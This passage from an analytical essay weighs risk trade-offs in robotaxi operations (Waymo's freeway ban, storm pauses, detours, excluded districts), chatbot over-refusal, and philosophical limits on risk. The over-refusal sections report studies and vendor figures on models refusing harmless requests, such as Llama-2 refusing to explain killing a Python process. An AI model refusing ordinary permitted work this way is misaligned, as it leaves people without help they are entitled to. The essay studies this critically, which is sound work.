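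The company's better evidence is its overall record, which Sataua reports for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo says that, compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. On those numbers, a city that replaced its human drivers with Waymos would have far fewer crash injuries.

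Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so miles driven by earlier versions may not show how safe the current one is. More important for the ban, most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets, because Waymo offered passengers freeway rides only from November 2025 until May. A driver can be excellent in town but dangerous on the freeway, and the DMV did not restrict Waymo's service in town.

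The ban therefore doesn't conflict with the crash figures, but neither side's evidence shows whether it made Californians safer. Human drivers are also dangerous around roadworks, where crashes in the United States have recently killed about 900 people a year, most of them motorists. If the rates were known, a regulator could compare the danger per freeway mile from a Waymo with that from the human drivers who replace it. Without them, the DMV had to choose which error to risk. It chose to lose some good rides rather than risk a car hitting a worker. It said it would lift the restriction when Waymo could show that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That seems reasonable for a fault that had come back twice.

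### Storms in November

The day after the DMV's announcement, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes two lanes under water, with more spouting from the manholes. Unlike a car that had failed to stop for a flood in April, a Waymo stopped in front of the water, but it stayed there and held up the people behind it in one of the few lanes that drivers could still use.

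Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day because of rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The following week it paused service ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving. The company and San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced the pause, which was to start on Monday 23 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A pause based on a forecast covers every road in the region, including the many that will stay passable, and starts before anyone knows which ones those are. But it gives people time to arrange other transport or postpone their trips, and it prevents cars from getting stuck and blocking ambulances.

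### Displaced risk

Displaced risk is danger that moves to another road, person or time when a system avoids an action. A car that leaves the freeway takes its passenger through more junctions. If a robotaxi won't come because a road is flooded, the passenger may drive herself, perhaps an hour later, in the dark, with the road still flooded. Avoiding a road reduces danger only if the substitute trip is safer, counting everyone either trip puts at risk.

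For human drivers, leaving the freeway usually fails this test. In official American figures, interstates have long had fewer than half as many deaths per mile as other roads, because they have no oncoming traffic, no crossings and almost no pedestrians. If that ratio applied to a particular journey, a passenger would be more than twice as likely to die on ten miles of ordinary roads as on ten miles of freeway, and the ordinary route would have to be less than half as long to be equally safe.

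The ratio may not apply to Waymo. "Other roads" include fast rural ones, which are much deadlier than city streets, and the figures describe human drivers, who understand traffic cones. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways* (2026) quotes the journalist Andrew Hawkins, who says the industry expected freeways to be the easy part, but Waymo drove millions of miles in cities and then struggled on the interstate. Its cars may well be safer on city streets than on freeways, even though the opposite is true of human drivers. Showing that would require crash rates for Waymo's cars on each type of road.

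What replaces a refused trip also depends on the rider. For *Disruptive Transportation* (2017), Regina Clewlow and Gouri Shankar Mishra surveyed people in seven large American cities. They estimated that 49% to 61% of ride-hailing trips would otherwise not have happened, or would have been made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, and that the rest would have been made by car. People answered a hypothetical question about trips with human drivers, so these shares are only a rough guide to what Waymo's riders do in a storm.

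The mixture matters because the alternatives differ so much in risk. Per mile, taking a bus or train is far less deadly than riding in a car, while walking and cycling are more dangerous. The table gives invented figures for riders a robotaxi has turned away.

| What the rider does instead | Share of riders | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Travels in a human-driven car | 50% | 12 |
| Takes a bus or train | 30% | 1 |
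| Stays at home | 20% | 0 |

On average, the substitutes lead to 6.3 crashes per million refused trips. Refusing those trips therefore prevents 3.7 crashes if the robotaxi would have crashed 10 times, but causes 1.3 additional crashes if it would have crashed 5 times. The company records zero crashes for these trips in both cases, so its records can't show whether refusing them prevented crashes or caused more.

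### Driving after September 2001

The best-known evidence of displaced risk comes from air travel. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a time. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of earlier years. He estimated that there were about 350 extra deaths, more than the number of people killed aboard the four hijacked planes. In a 2006 paper, he extended the comparison to a full year, during which traffic on interstate highways rose, and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

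The argument depends on two claims, that people drove because they were afraid to fly and that the extra driving caused the extra deaths. Jenny Su and colleagues disputed both in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009). They found that deaths rose mainly in the Northeast, close to the attacks, along with impaired driving. They thought the rise in deaths was more likely due to people driving worse under stress than to people driving further out of fear.

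Other work supports Gigerenzer. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon controlled for factors such as weather and economic conditions and estimated an even larger toll, perhaps 2,300 deaths. In 2012, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer re-examined the regional pattern and found that driving and deaths had risen most near New York and in states with more opportunity to drive, as one would expect if people had swapped planes for cars. Stress can explain an effect near New York, but it doesn't easily explain why the road network should matter.

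Some displacement probably occurred, though its size is uncertain. The example is a reason to look for harm from robotaxi refusals outside the operators' own records, because the extra road deaths were spread across thousands of separate crashes and no airline had any reason to count them. It doesn't show that refusals usually do more harm than good. Flying is so much safer than driving that almost any switch to the road increases deaths, whereas the difference in safety between a robotaxi and its alternatives may be small or may favor either one.

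### Safer routes and what they cost

A car can take a different road instead of cancelling a trip. John Krumm and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft estimated the benefit of safer routes in *Risk-Aware Planning* (2017). They trained one model to estimate the traffic on each road and another to estimate the probability of a crash from the traffic, road type and conditions such as weather. An ordinary route-finding algorithm could then minimize the total probability of a crash instead of the travel time. On average, the safest route took 1.7 times as long as the fastest and was about half as dangerous.

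Few people would accept a 34-minute drive in place of a 20-minute one every day, even for half the risk. Krumm and Horvitz therefore also showed how to find routes in between, which trade some safety for time. Safer routes added proportionally less time in *Navigating to safety* (2022), Soheil Sohrabi and Dominique Lord's study of routes between five metropolitan areas in Texas. Taking a route that cut the travel time by 8% could raise the risk of a crash by 23%. In other words, a driver could lower the risk by about 19% by accepting a journey about 9% longer.

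The Texan detour adds about a third as much time per unit of risk avoided as Krumm and Horvitz's safest route. The roads differ, but some of the gap is to be expected because one dangerous junction may be easy to avoid, while avoiding all of them requires a long detour.

Both studies calculated the benefit from past crashes, and nobody assigned drivers to routes to see whether they crashed less. A road may have a bad record because of who uses it, such as young men late at night, so a careful driver would gain less by avoiding it than the model predicts. If a navigation app sent everyone down the safe road, the extra traffic would also change that road's risk. The crashes involved human drivers, so a robotaxi might need a different list of dangerous roads, with construction zones near the top.

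An invented case shows how to decide whether a detour is worth taking. The direct road has a crash probability of 2 in 100,000, and the detour, over its whole length, has 1 in 100,000. The detour takes ten minutes longer, and the passenger values time at 20 dollars an hour, so it costs her 3.33 dollars. It prevents one crash in every 100,000 trips. It is worth taking if

cost of a crash > 3.33 ÷ 0.00001, or about 333,000 dollars.

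This is the rule for weighing false alarms, with the lost ten minutes in place of a needless biopsy. Whether an average crash costs that much depends mostly on how often crashes kill. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 13.2 million dollars. Counting only deaths, the detour would be worthwhile if about one crash in 40 killed somebody, but fewer than one in 100 crashes reported to American police is fatal. Counting injuries narrows the gap, but a ten-minute detour is probably not worthwhile to avoid ordinary collisions in town. It would be well worth taking to avoid a road where the likely crash is a car sinking in floodwater or hitting a road crew at 65 mph.

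A planner with a fixed risk limit can't make this distinction. If its limit were 1.5 in 100,000, the car would take the detour whether it added a minute or an hour. The one-minute detour is worthwhile if a crash costs more than about 33,000 dollars, but the one-hour detour is worthwhile only if a crash costs more than 2 million. If the cost is set lower than that, the car is overcautious when it takes the one-hour detour.

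The number of passengers affects the comparison less than it seems to, because each additional passenger adds both lost time and another person who could be injured in a crash. People outside the car affect it more, since they share the danger but lose no time. A passenger in a hurry might gladly choose her own level of risk, but a pedestrian on the faster road would have no say. The comparison also assumes that a chance of killing someone may be weighed against minutes, which some moral philosophers deny.

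### When a whole district is off the map

When an operator excludes an area, passengers travelling through the city lose a few minutes to a detour, but the area's residents lose the service altogether. Suppose that 3 of a district's 40 streets flood, and the operator removes all 40 because it can't predict which will be under water. Residents of the 37 dry streets lose the service too, and those who cannot drive, because of age, disability or the cost of a car, lose the most. A citywide average would hide this, because if the district produces 2% of the city's trips, the operator can refuse them all and still report that it accepts 98% of requests.

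In 2012, Microsoft patented a way of planning walking routes that could steer people away from areas with high rates of violent crime, and critics nicknamed it the "avoid ghetto" feature. Walkers who follow such a route may be safer, but the shops on the avoided streets lose customers, and emptier streets may become more dangerous for the people who still have to use them.

Adding up harms and benefits across a city doesn't determine who should bear the harms. An operator that judges the exclusion worthwhile overall could still compensate the residents, for example with a pick-up point on the nearest dry road or a human driver at the same fare. If the operator finds even that too expensive, the exclusion may have seemed worthwhile only because the residents bore the losses.

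A road can also stay excluded after the hazard is gone. When a car enters a road it should have refused, the result is an incident, a filing and perhaps a recall, as with the 24 freeway entries that Waymo recorded in 2026. Refusing a safe road produces nothing that anyone would report. Because the cars no longer go there, they also collect no evidence that the drains work again or that construction has finished. Engineers who learn only from incidents will therefore keep adding exclusions and seldom remove them.

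The remedy is to keep testing some of the refused roads more safely. Sataua notes that Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the company can see how the software would have handled each closure while a person is ready to step in. Similar test drives through a flood-prone district after each storm would show how many of the refused streets had been passable.

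## Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

A chatbot over-refuses when it treats a harmless request as dangerous and declines it. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a player who asks, "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" The player wants help with a video game, so a refusal is a false alarm. A missed case, which researchers call harmful compliance, occurs when the chatbot gives unsafe help with a harmful request.

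Some false refusals are absurd. A programmer who wants to stop a running program may ask how to "kill" a process in Python. Llama-2, a model Meta released in 2023, replied that it could not help anyone harm "any living being, including a Python process".

### Measuring both errors

Researchers built tests for over-refusal because ordinary questions rarely trigger it. XSTest pairs safe questions with unsafe ones that look similar, and OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Tests also need unsafe prompts, because a chatbot that answered every request would get a perfect score on harmless prompts alone.

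The Python example comes from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, in which Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both errors in 21 models that anyone can download. They collected more than 7 million responses to four sets of prompts, including XSTest and OR-Bench. Another language model then labelled each response as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help. The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench.

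| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given unsafe help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe help with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures. Across all the models, the correlation between the two error rates was almost zero (−0.03), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting how well it blocks harm.

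That conclusion is too strong. Airavata accounts for much of the result, and without it the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.4. Among the remaining models, those that refused more harmless requests tended to give less unsafe help, although with so few models this could be chance. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as in how readily they refuse, so even if the true correlation across models were zero, developers would still face the trade-off within any one model.

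False refusals are also much easier to count than unsafe help. When a second model labelled the same responses, its results matched the first judge's almost perfectly for false refusals (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly for unsafe help (0.36). On one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe help 0.11% of the time according to one judge's labels and 1.12% according to the other's.

The false refusals were more common for some groups than for others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts about social groups overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Developers presumably trained these models to refuse hateful requests, but some of the false refusals affect the people that training should protect.

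### How safety training produces false refusals

To make a model safe, developers commonly train it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. The requests often contain words such as "kill" or "blow up", and most of the refusals open with a similar apology. A model can therefore fit the examples by linking alarming words to the apology, without learning to tell what the person wants.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this explanation by changing only the refusals. They separated the stock apology in each of 256 safety examples from the reasons that followed it, then trained models on different versions of these refusals together with 1,024 ordinary examples. After training on apologies and reasons, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it warned against blowing up the house and gave instructions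 for the balloon.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests from two harmless sets and two harmful ones.

| Refusals used in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Apology only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

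Training the model on reasons for refusing that named the harmful act, such as counterfeiting money, nearly doubled the share of harmless requests it answered. Compliance with harmful requests also rose, by two or three percentage points. On four harder tests that include attempts to trick the model, training on reasons alone left it about as safe as training on both apologies and reasons.

Developers can also train models on helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous, but the models still refuse some of these requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to interference between training examples.

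Each example changes the model's parameters in a direction given by its gradient. The harmful examples all have similar targets, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. Helpful answers vary more, and their gradients are more scattered. For a harmless question about balloons, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes m by about

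η (r − a) · h,

where h is the combined gradient of the harmful examples, r is the gradient from training the model to refuse the balloon question, and a is the gradient from training it to answer. In Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues found that h was more similar to r than to a. Training on harmful requests therefore tends to raise m, which makes a refusal of the balloon question more likely, even though every example has the correct label.

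They also found that the model's middle layers represent harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them differently, but that the two groups increasingly overlap in later layers. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two-dimensional plots of a much larger space. If the finding is right, the model has information that distinguishes the two kinds of request but uses that information poorly when it answers.

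### Remedies that reduce one error without increasing the other

Chen and colleagues compute gradients from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, then remove the part that lies along the main directions of the harmful requests' gradients. They also train the model to represent the two groups differently. They tested this method on three older models, using 500 training examples.

Llama-2-7B originally answered 26% of a hard set of harmless OR-Bench prompts. The new method raised this to 77%, while ordinary training on the same examples raised it to 66%. The model's score on one safety test stayed at 96% throughout, but its score on another fell from 99.8% to 98.6% with the new method. Most of the improvement in answering harmless prompts came from the correct labels, so interference between gradients can't be the whole explanation for over-refusal. In Gemma-7B, however, ordinary training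 reduced the share of harmless prompts answered from 62% to 58%, while the new method raised it to 70% and improved both safety scores.

Qi and colleagues adjust the model's word choices as it writes, without retraining it. Their method strengthens a refusal when the model is already clearly inclined to refuse, and weakens it otherwise. In Llama-3-8B, false refusals fell from 33% to 17%, and the model still refused 99% of malicious requests, so the method made the model better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. An earlier method that weakened refusals for every request mostly raised the threshold for refusing. It cut false refusals to 20%, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 99% to 92%.

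### What the leading companies report

The models in these experiments are small or old, and figures for the strongest chatbots come mainly from their makers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives both error rates for several models. Anthropic tested each model with and without the system prompt (standing instructions) that it uses on its Claude.ai website.

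| Model | Harmless requests refused: alone | With system prompt | Harmful requests given harmful help: alone | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

The system prompt made every model refuse more harmless requests and help with fewer harmful ones. For Fable 5.1, it prevented about 49 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests and added about 3 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common harmful requests are. If one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, and real requests resemble the test, the prompt causes about 7 false refusals for each harmful response it prevents. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it causes about 70. Anthropic also graded responses to the harmful requests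 strictly, and many of those it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

These figures leave out Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block some of them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is open to the public and has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". They block less defensive programming than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than Opus 5's.

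When a classifier stopped a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes two outside tests that found higher rates. Artificial Analysis saw the switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures can be correct, because the rate can be low on average and still be very high for biologists.

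OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add excessive caveats. OpenAI shows this in a chart and gives no rates in the text. If both errors fell, Astra is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

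OpenAI has also trained Astra to be stricter with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. That makes sense if misuse is more common among those users, but innocent users who are flagged will get more false refusals than anyone else.

### Policies on unhelpful answers

Both companies treat an unhelpful answer as having a downside. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic says that refusing is not automatically safe. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It may grant others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage. In the terms used for cancer screening, a threshold of one in a million means counting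 one misuse as about as bad as a million false refusals.

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5 in 2025. Its earlier training taught models to either answer or refuse, which works badly for subjects such as biology, where a general explanation may be harmless but detailed instructions may not be. The newer method, called safe completions, penalises responses that break OpenAI's safety policy, with larger penalties for worse violations, and rewards the rest for being helpful. A model can explain how a disease spreads without giving laboratory instructions. If it has to refuse, OpenAI rewards it more for explaining why and suggesting a safe alternative.

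This gives the model more choices than a single threshold does, but it makes overcaution harder to measure, because a vague answer may be useless to a doctor without counting as a refusal. Kim and Kim therefore had their judge separate real help from partial refusals and overcautious replies.

### Whether to accept false refusals

A false refusal usually wastes a few minutes, while help with a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths. If one such misuse is as bad as 10 million false refusals, the chatbot should refuse whenever the chance of misuse is above one in 10 million. This threshold is more reasonable than it sounds, because one in 10 million among 500 million users is 50 people.

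Some people planning an attack will lie to a chatbot, for example by posing as a student or a doctor. Tumour detection doesn't involve this kind of deception. Such lies make dangerous requests look more like innocent ones, so the chatbot is likely to be worst at telling them apart where a mistake would do the most harm.

The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* adds that the realistic alternative to Fable with its classifiers is a weaker model for every request. Users who complain about the classifiers may imagine they could have the same model without them. Being sent to the weaker model 5% of the time is better than using it all the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise says that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. This is a good reason to prefer a guarded model to no model, but it doesn't show that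 the guards are set correctly. If Anthropic could release the model just as safely with a 1% rate, the other four percentage points would be overcaution.

The main reply is that false refusals can do far more harm than wasting a few minutes, and that developers rarely hear about the harm. A nurse may ask how much of a drug is fatal because a patient has just swallowed some. A woman may ask how stalkers track phones because she thinks her former partner is tracking hers. A tenant may need to know when a landlord can legally change the locks. In cybersecurity, a refusal can leave a company open to attack, because its engineers often need the same knowledge as the attackers.

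People who get a refusal may also turn to a less careful source. They might ask an online forum, or download a model such as DeepSeek-R1-7B, which gave unsafe help with 30% of the harmful OR-Bench requests. It is unclear how often this happens, because tests of over-refusal end when the chatbot refuses. Malicious users can switch sources too, so a refusal prevents only the harm they could not have done without the chatbot.

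Suppose people ask a chatbot 10 million questions a year about dangerous combinations of medicines, and one in 100,000 of those questions, or 100 in total, comes from someone who wants to poison another person. If 99 of those 100 people could easily find the answer elsewhere, refusing every question prevents one death. If one in a million of the honest askers dies because the chatbot wouldn't warn them, refusing also causes about 10 deaths. With the same numbers, refusing would be far better if the questions were about making a virus that could kill a million people.

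The case for accepting false refusals is strong for the few subjects where one misuse could be catastrophic and the chatbot's help would be hard to get elsewhere, but weak for most questions about medicine, law and personal safety. Some people would forbid help with weapons of mass destruction regardless of how the harms and benefits compare, but even they need a threshold for deciding which requests the rule covers.

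For these few subjects, developers can reduce false refusals by finding out who is asking. Anthropic gives vetted individuals and organisations access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Vetting gives the company evidence that the wording of a request cannot provide, so it can help more legitimate researchers without loosening safeguards for everyone else. Vetting does little for someone who needs an answer before the checks are finished.

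## Forbidding a risk or weighing it

An absolute constraint is a rule against a kind of act that holds whatever good the act would do. A developer adopts one by forbidding a chatbot to help with biological weapons, however useful the help might be. The most familiar example is a constraint against killing innocent people. Someone who accepts it will not kill one innocent person, however many headaches that would cure, and will object to the threshold formula because it gives every harm a finite weight.

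The constraint is easy to apply when an agent knows that an act will kill, but a car's planner has only probabilities, and these create a dilemma.

1. Killing an innocent person is wrong, however much good it would do.
2. Every drive carries some chance of killing an innocent person.
3. The constraint must therefore cover any chance of killing, or only certain killing, or every chance above some cut-off.
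4. If it covers any chance of killing, it forbids all driving.
5. If it covers only certain killing, it permits grave risks.
6. If it has a cut-off, someone must give a reason for putting the cut-off in one place and not another.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, rejects all three versions of the constraint. A ban on any chance of killing would rule out much more than driving, because anyone who goes near another person might pass on a fatal infection, and even someone who stays at home might leave the gas on. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's remark that people who avoided every such risk would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move", much like the robot that froze in a crowd.

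A rule that forbids only actions certain to kill someone would permit a driver with a good enough reason to take a blind bend at 100 mph on the wrong side of the road, because the driver might meet nobody. Almost nothing in ordinary life is certain, so the rule would almost never apply.

The remaining option is a cut-off for the risk of breaking a duty. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% chance of breaking a duty should be acceptable if a 28% chance is out of the question, then offers a reason for one particular cut-off. A man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon painting a friend's house. He would enjoy the game more, but keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any loss. If the chance that he promised is p, painting has a chance p of turning out at least as well as an innocent afternoon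 at the game, since it is that good only if he promised. Going to the game has a chance of 1 − p. Once p reaches 50%, painting has at least as good a chance as the game of reaching every level of value, so he has no reason to choose the game.

This puts the cut-off at 50% without an arbitrary choice, but 50% is very lax. Tarsney concedes that a judge shouldn't disregard a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and leaves room for stricter limits on other grounds. A car company needs a limit many thousands of times lower, which the argument doesn't supply.

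### How permitted risks add up

Wherever the cut-off lies, acts whose risks each fall below it can exceed it together. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, made this objection with an example that Tarsney retells. Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He may shoot a skier who means to kill, but never one who hasn't noticed the danger, and he can't be sure which kind either skier is.

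Suppose the cut-off is a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. Huemer uses these figures for two criminal defendants in the essay *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*. Considered separately, each skier may be shot. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the marksman may not shoot both. If he can hit both with one bullet, the rule seems to forbid that shot but allow two separate ones.

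Suppose a robotaxi company runs 500,000 trips a week, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone (an invented figure), and a constraint forbids any act whose chance of killing someone is above one in 100,000. Each trip is allowed. Together, the trips cause an expected 0.5 deaths a week, or about 26 a year, and the chance of at least one death in any week is 39%. If running the service for a week counts as a single act, the constraint forbids it, and would forbid any service of more than about ten trips a week.

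An absolutist could keep a running total, so that each trip uses up part of a fixed allowance. Huemer replies that even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the cut-off, millions of trials would take the total far beyond it. It is also unclear whose risks to count. If the total includes everyone's risks, a jury may have to acquit because of other juries' earlier verdicts. If it includes only the agent's own, an experienced juror needs stronger evidence than a new one. Similarly, a company with 500,000 trips would have to make each one ten times as safe as a company with 50,000 would, and it could avoid this by splitting into ten firms.

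*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends a cut-off for constraints that rest on what an individual can object to. One way to apply this idea is to limit the risk to each potential victim. Such a limit suits a fleet better, because the fleet's trips spread their danger over a whole city. If two million people share the danger equally, each has a one-in-four-million chance of dying in a given week.

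Huemer tests a limit of this kind, which forbids imposing more than a 10% risk on any one person. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The rule forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk. A limit on the risk to each person is still worth having, because it stops an operator from concentrating danger on one street, but it can't be the only limit.

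A reader's comment below Huemer's essay suggests another solution. Sensible people know that at least one of their beliefs is false, yet they don't knowingly believe anything false. Likewise, a company may know that its cars will kill someone this year without knowingly killing anyone on any particular trip. On this view, the limit applies to each trip separately rather than to all trips combined. A regulator who set a maximum death rate per mile would do much the same, and could defend it by arguing that more driving brings more benefits as well as more deaths. An absolutist can't use that defence, because no benefit counts beyond the cut-off.

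Tarsney also judges each choice separately, even when the marksman carries out two of them with one bullet, and admits that this has a drawback. If the marksman could only shoot both skiers or neither, he would face a single choice, and the rule would forbid him to shoot. Whether he may fire the same bullet at the same two people therefore depends on whether he could have shot just one of them.

Tarsney shows that the problem extends beyond the skier example by moving from small risks to certain killing in short steps. If one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then 1,000 people may each do so. Presumably, one person may also do so 1,000 times, or press a single button that does all 1,000 things at once. That button is almost certain to kill someone, and on average it kills ten people. It would be strange to allow it but forbid a button that kills exactly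 ten people and saves the same 10,000. Yet an absolute constraint against killing must forbid the second button. An absolutist therefore has to reject one of the steps, and each is hard to reject.

Huemer would give killing a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of causing a death. The weights then add up as the risks do, so if each trip does enough good to justify a one-in-a-million chance of a death, 500,000 equally useful trips together justify half an expected death. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $13.2 million. At that figure, each trip would need to do $13.20 worth of good, counting any danger it removes by replacing a riskier journey. Someone with a stricter view of killing can use a larger figure.

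### Barrington's rounding rule

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, tries to keep the constraint and still let people drive. The system gives every possible outcome two scores, one for how far the agent keeps or breaks its duties and one for how good the outcome is. Duty ranks above value, so no amount of good can make up for a worse duty score. For each act, the system adds up the duty scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and rounds this expected duty score to the nearest multiple of some number n. It picks the act with the best rounded score and breaks ties by choosing the act with the highest expected value, which it doesn't round.

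Without the rounding, exact ties would be rare, and the system would nearly always choose the act with the smallest chance of killing. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends a ranking without rounding and shows that it avoids the inconsistencies of a fixed cut-off. But under this ranking, the slightest prospect of doing right outweighs any amount of good.

Barrington's example is a drive to the supermarket. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing one person scores −1 and n is 0.001. A drive with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone has an expected duty score of −0.000001, which rounds to zero. Staying at home also scores zero, so the driver may go if the benefit of shopping outweighs the small risk. The risk still counts at this stage because a death is a bad outcome as well as a breach of duty. A drunk driver with a one-in-500 chance of killing someone scores −0.002,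 which doesn't round to zero, so no benefit from shopping could justify the trip.

Other philosophers would ignore small probabilities altogether. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, lets an agent disregard sufficiently remote outcomes, so someone may drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills despite the remote chance of a crash. Barrington's thesis describes one problem with such cut-offs: a driver who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a crash will ignore it even if the crash would set off the world's nuclear weapons. Under the rounding rule, that drive would score about −8,000, so the rule would forbid it.

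The other problem is that the verdict can depend on how finely someone describes the danger. Suppose a commander wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and risks below 0.3% may be ignored. If a stray missile would hit a building with 100 people in it, the commander must not fire. If it would hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 people in them, each disaster has only a 0.2% chance, so the commander may ignore both. The rounding rule gives the two tests the same score, −0.4. Smith proposes defining negligible outcomes by how abnormal they would be rather than how improbable they are.

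Rounding alone doesn't stop risks from adding up. With n at 0.001, the rule rounds anything below 0.0005 expected deaths to zero. Each robotaxi trip is far below that figure, but a week of trips adds up to 0.5 expected deaths. Barrington considers someone who splits a certain killing into many acts, each with a small chance of killing, and suggests making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risk, so that later acts in the series no longer round to zero. This prevents the agent from evading the rule by splitting up the killing, but it could also shut down the fleet. If the company is allowed only 0.0005 expected deaths a week, it has to stop after 500 trips, or about ten minutes of service.

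The company could ask for a larger n. To permit a week's service, n would have to be above 1, which would also permit a single reckless act with a 40% chance of killing someone. Barrington allows n to depend on the context, so the fleet and the reckless driver could have different values, but someone then has to decide which features of the context matter. If the fleet gets a larger n because it does more good, its benefits have helped to set a limit that should hold regardless of benefits, and the rule has become a way of weighing risks against benefits. If benefits play no part, the size of n is as arbitrary as the original cut-off. The period over which the company has to count its past risks is equally arbitrary.

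The rule also has an odd consequence, which Barrington accepts. In one example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers holds a bullet. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people; otherwise, it will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew the bullet was in the first chamber, he would have a duty not to pull the trigger, and if he knew it was elsewhere, he would have no reason to pull it. But when he doesn't know, the 1% chance of killing her rounds to zero (with a suitable n), the chance of saving many people breaks the tie, and he should pull the trigger. A system that followed this rule could therefore take an action that it would have rejected if it had checked the facts first, whatever they turned out to be.

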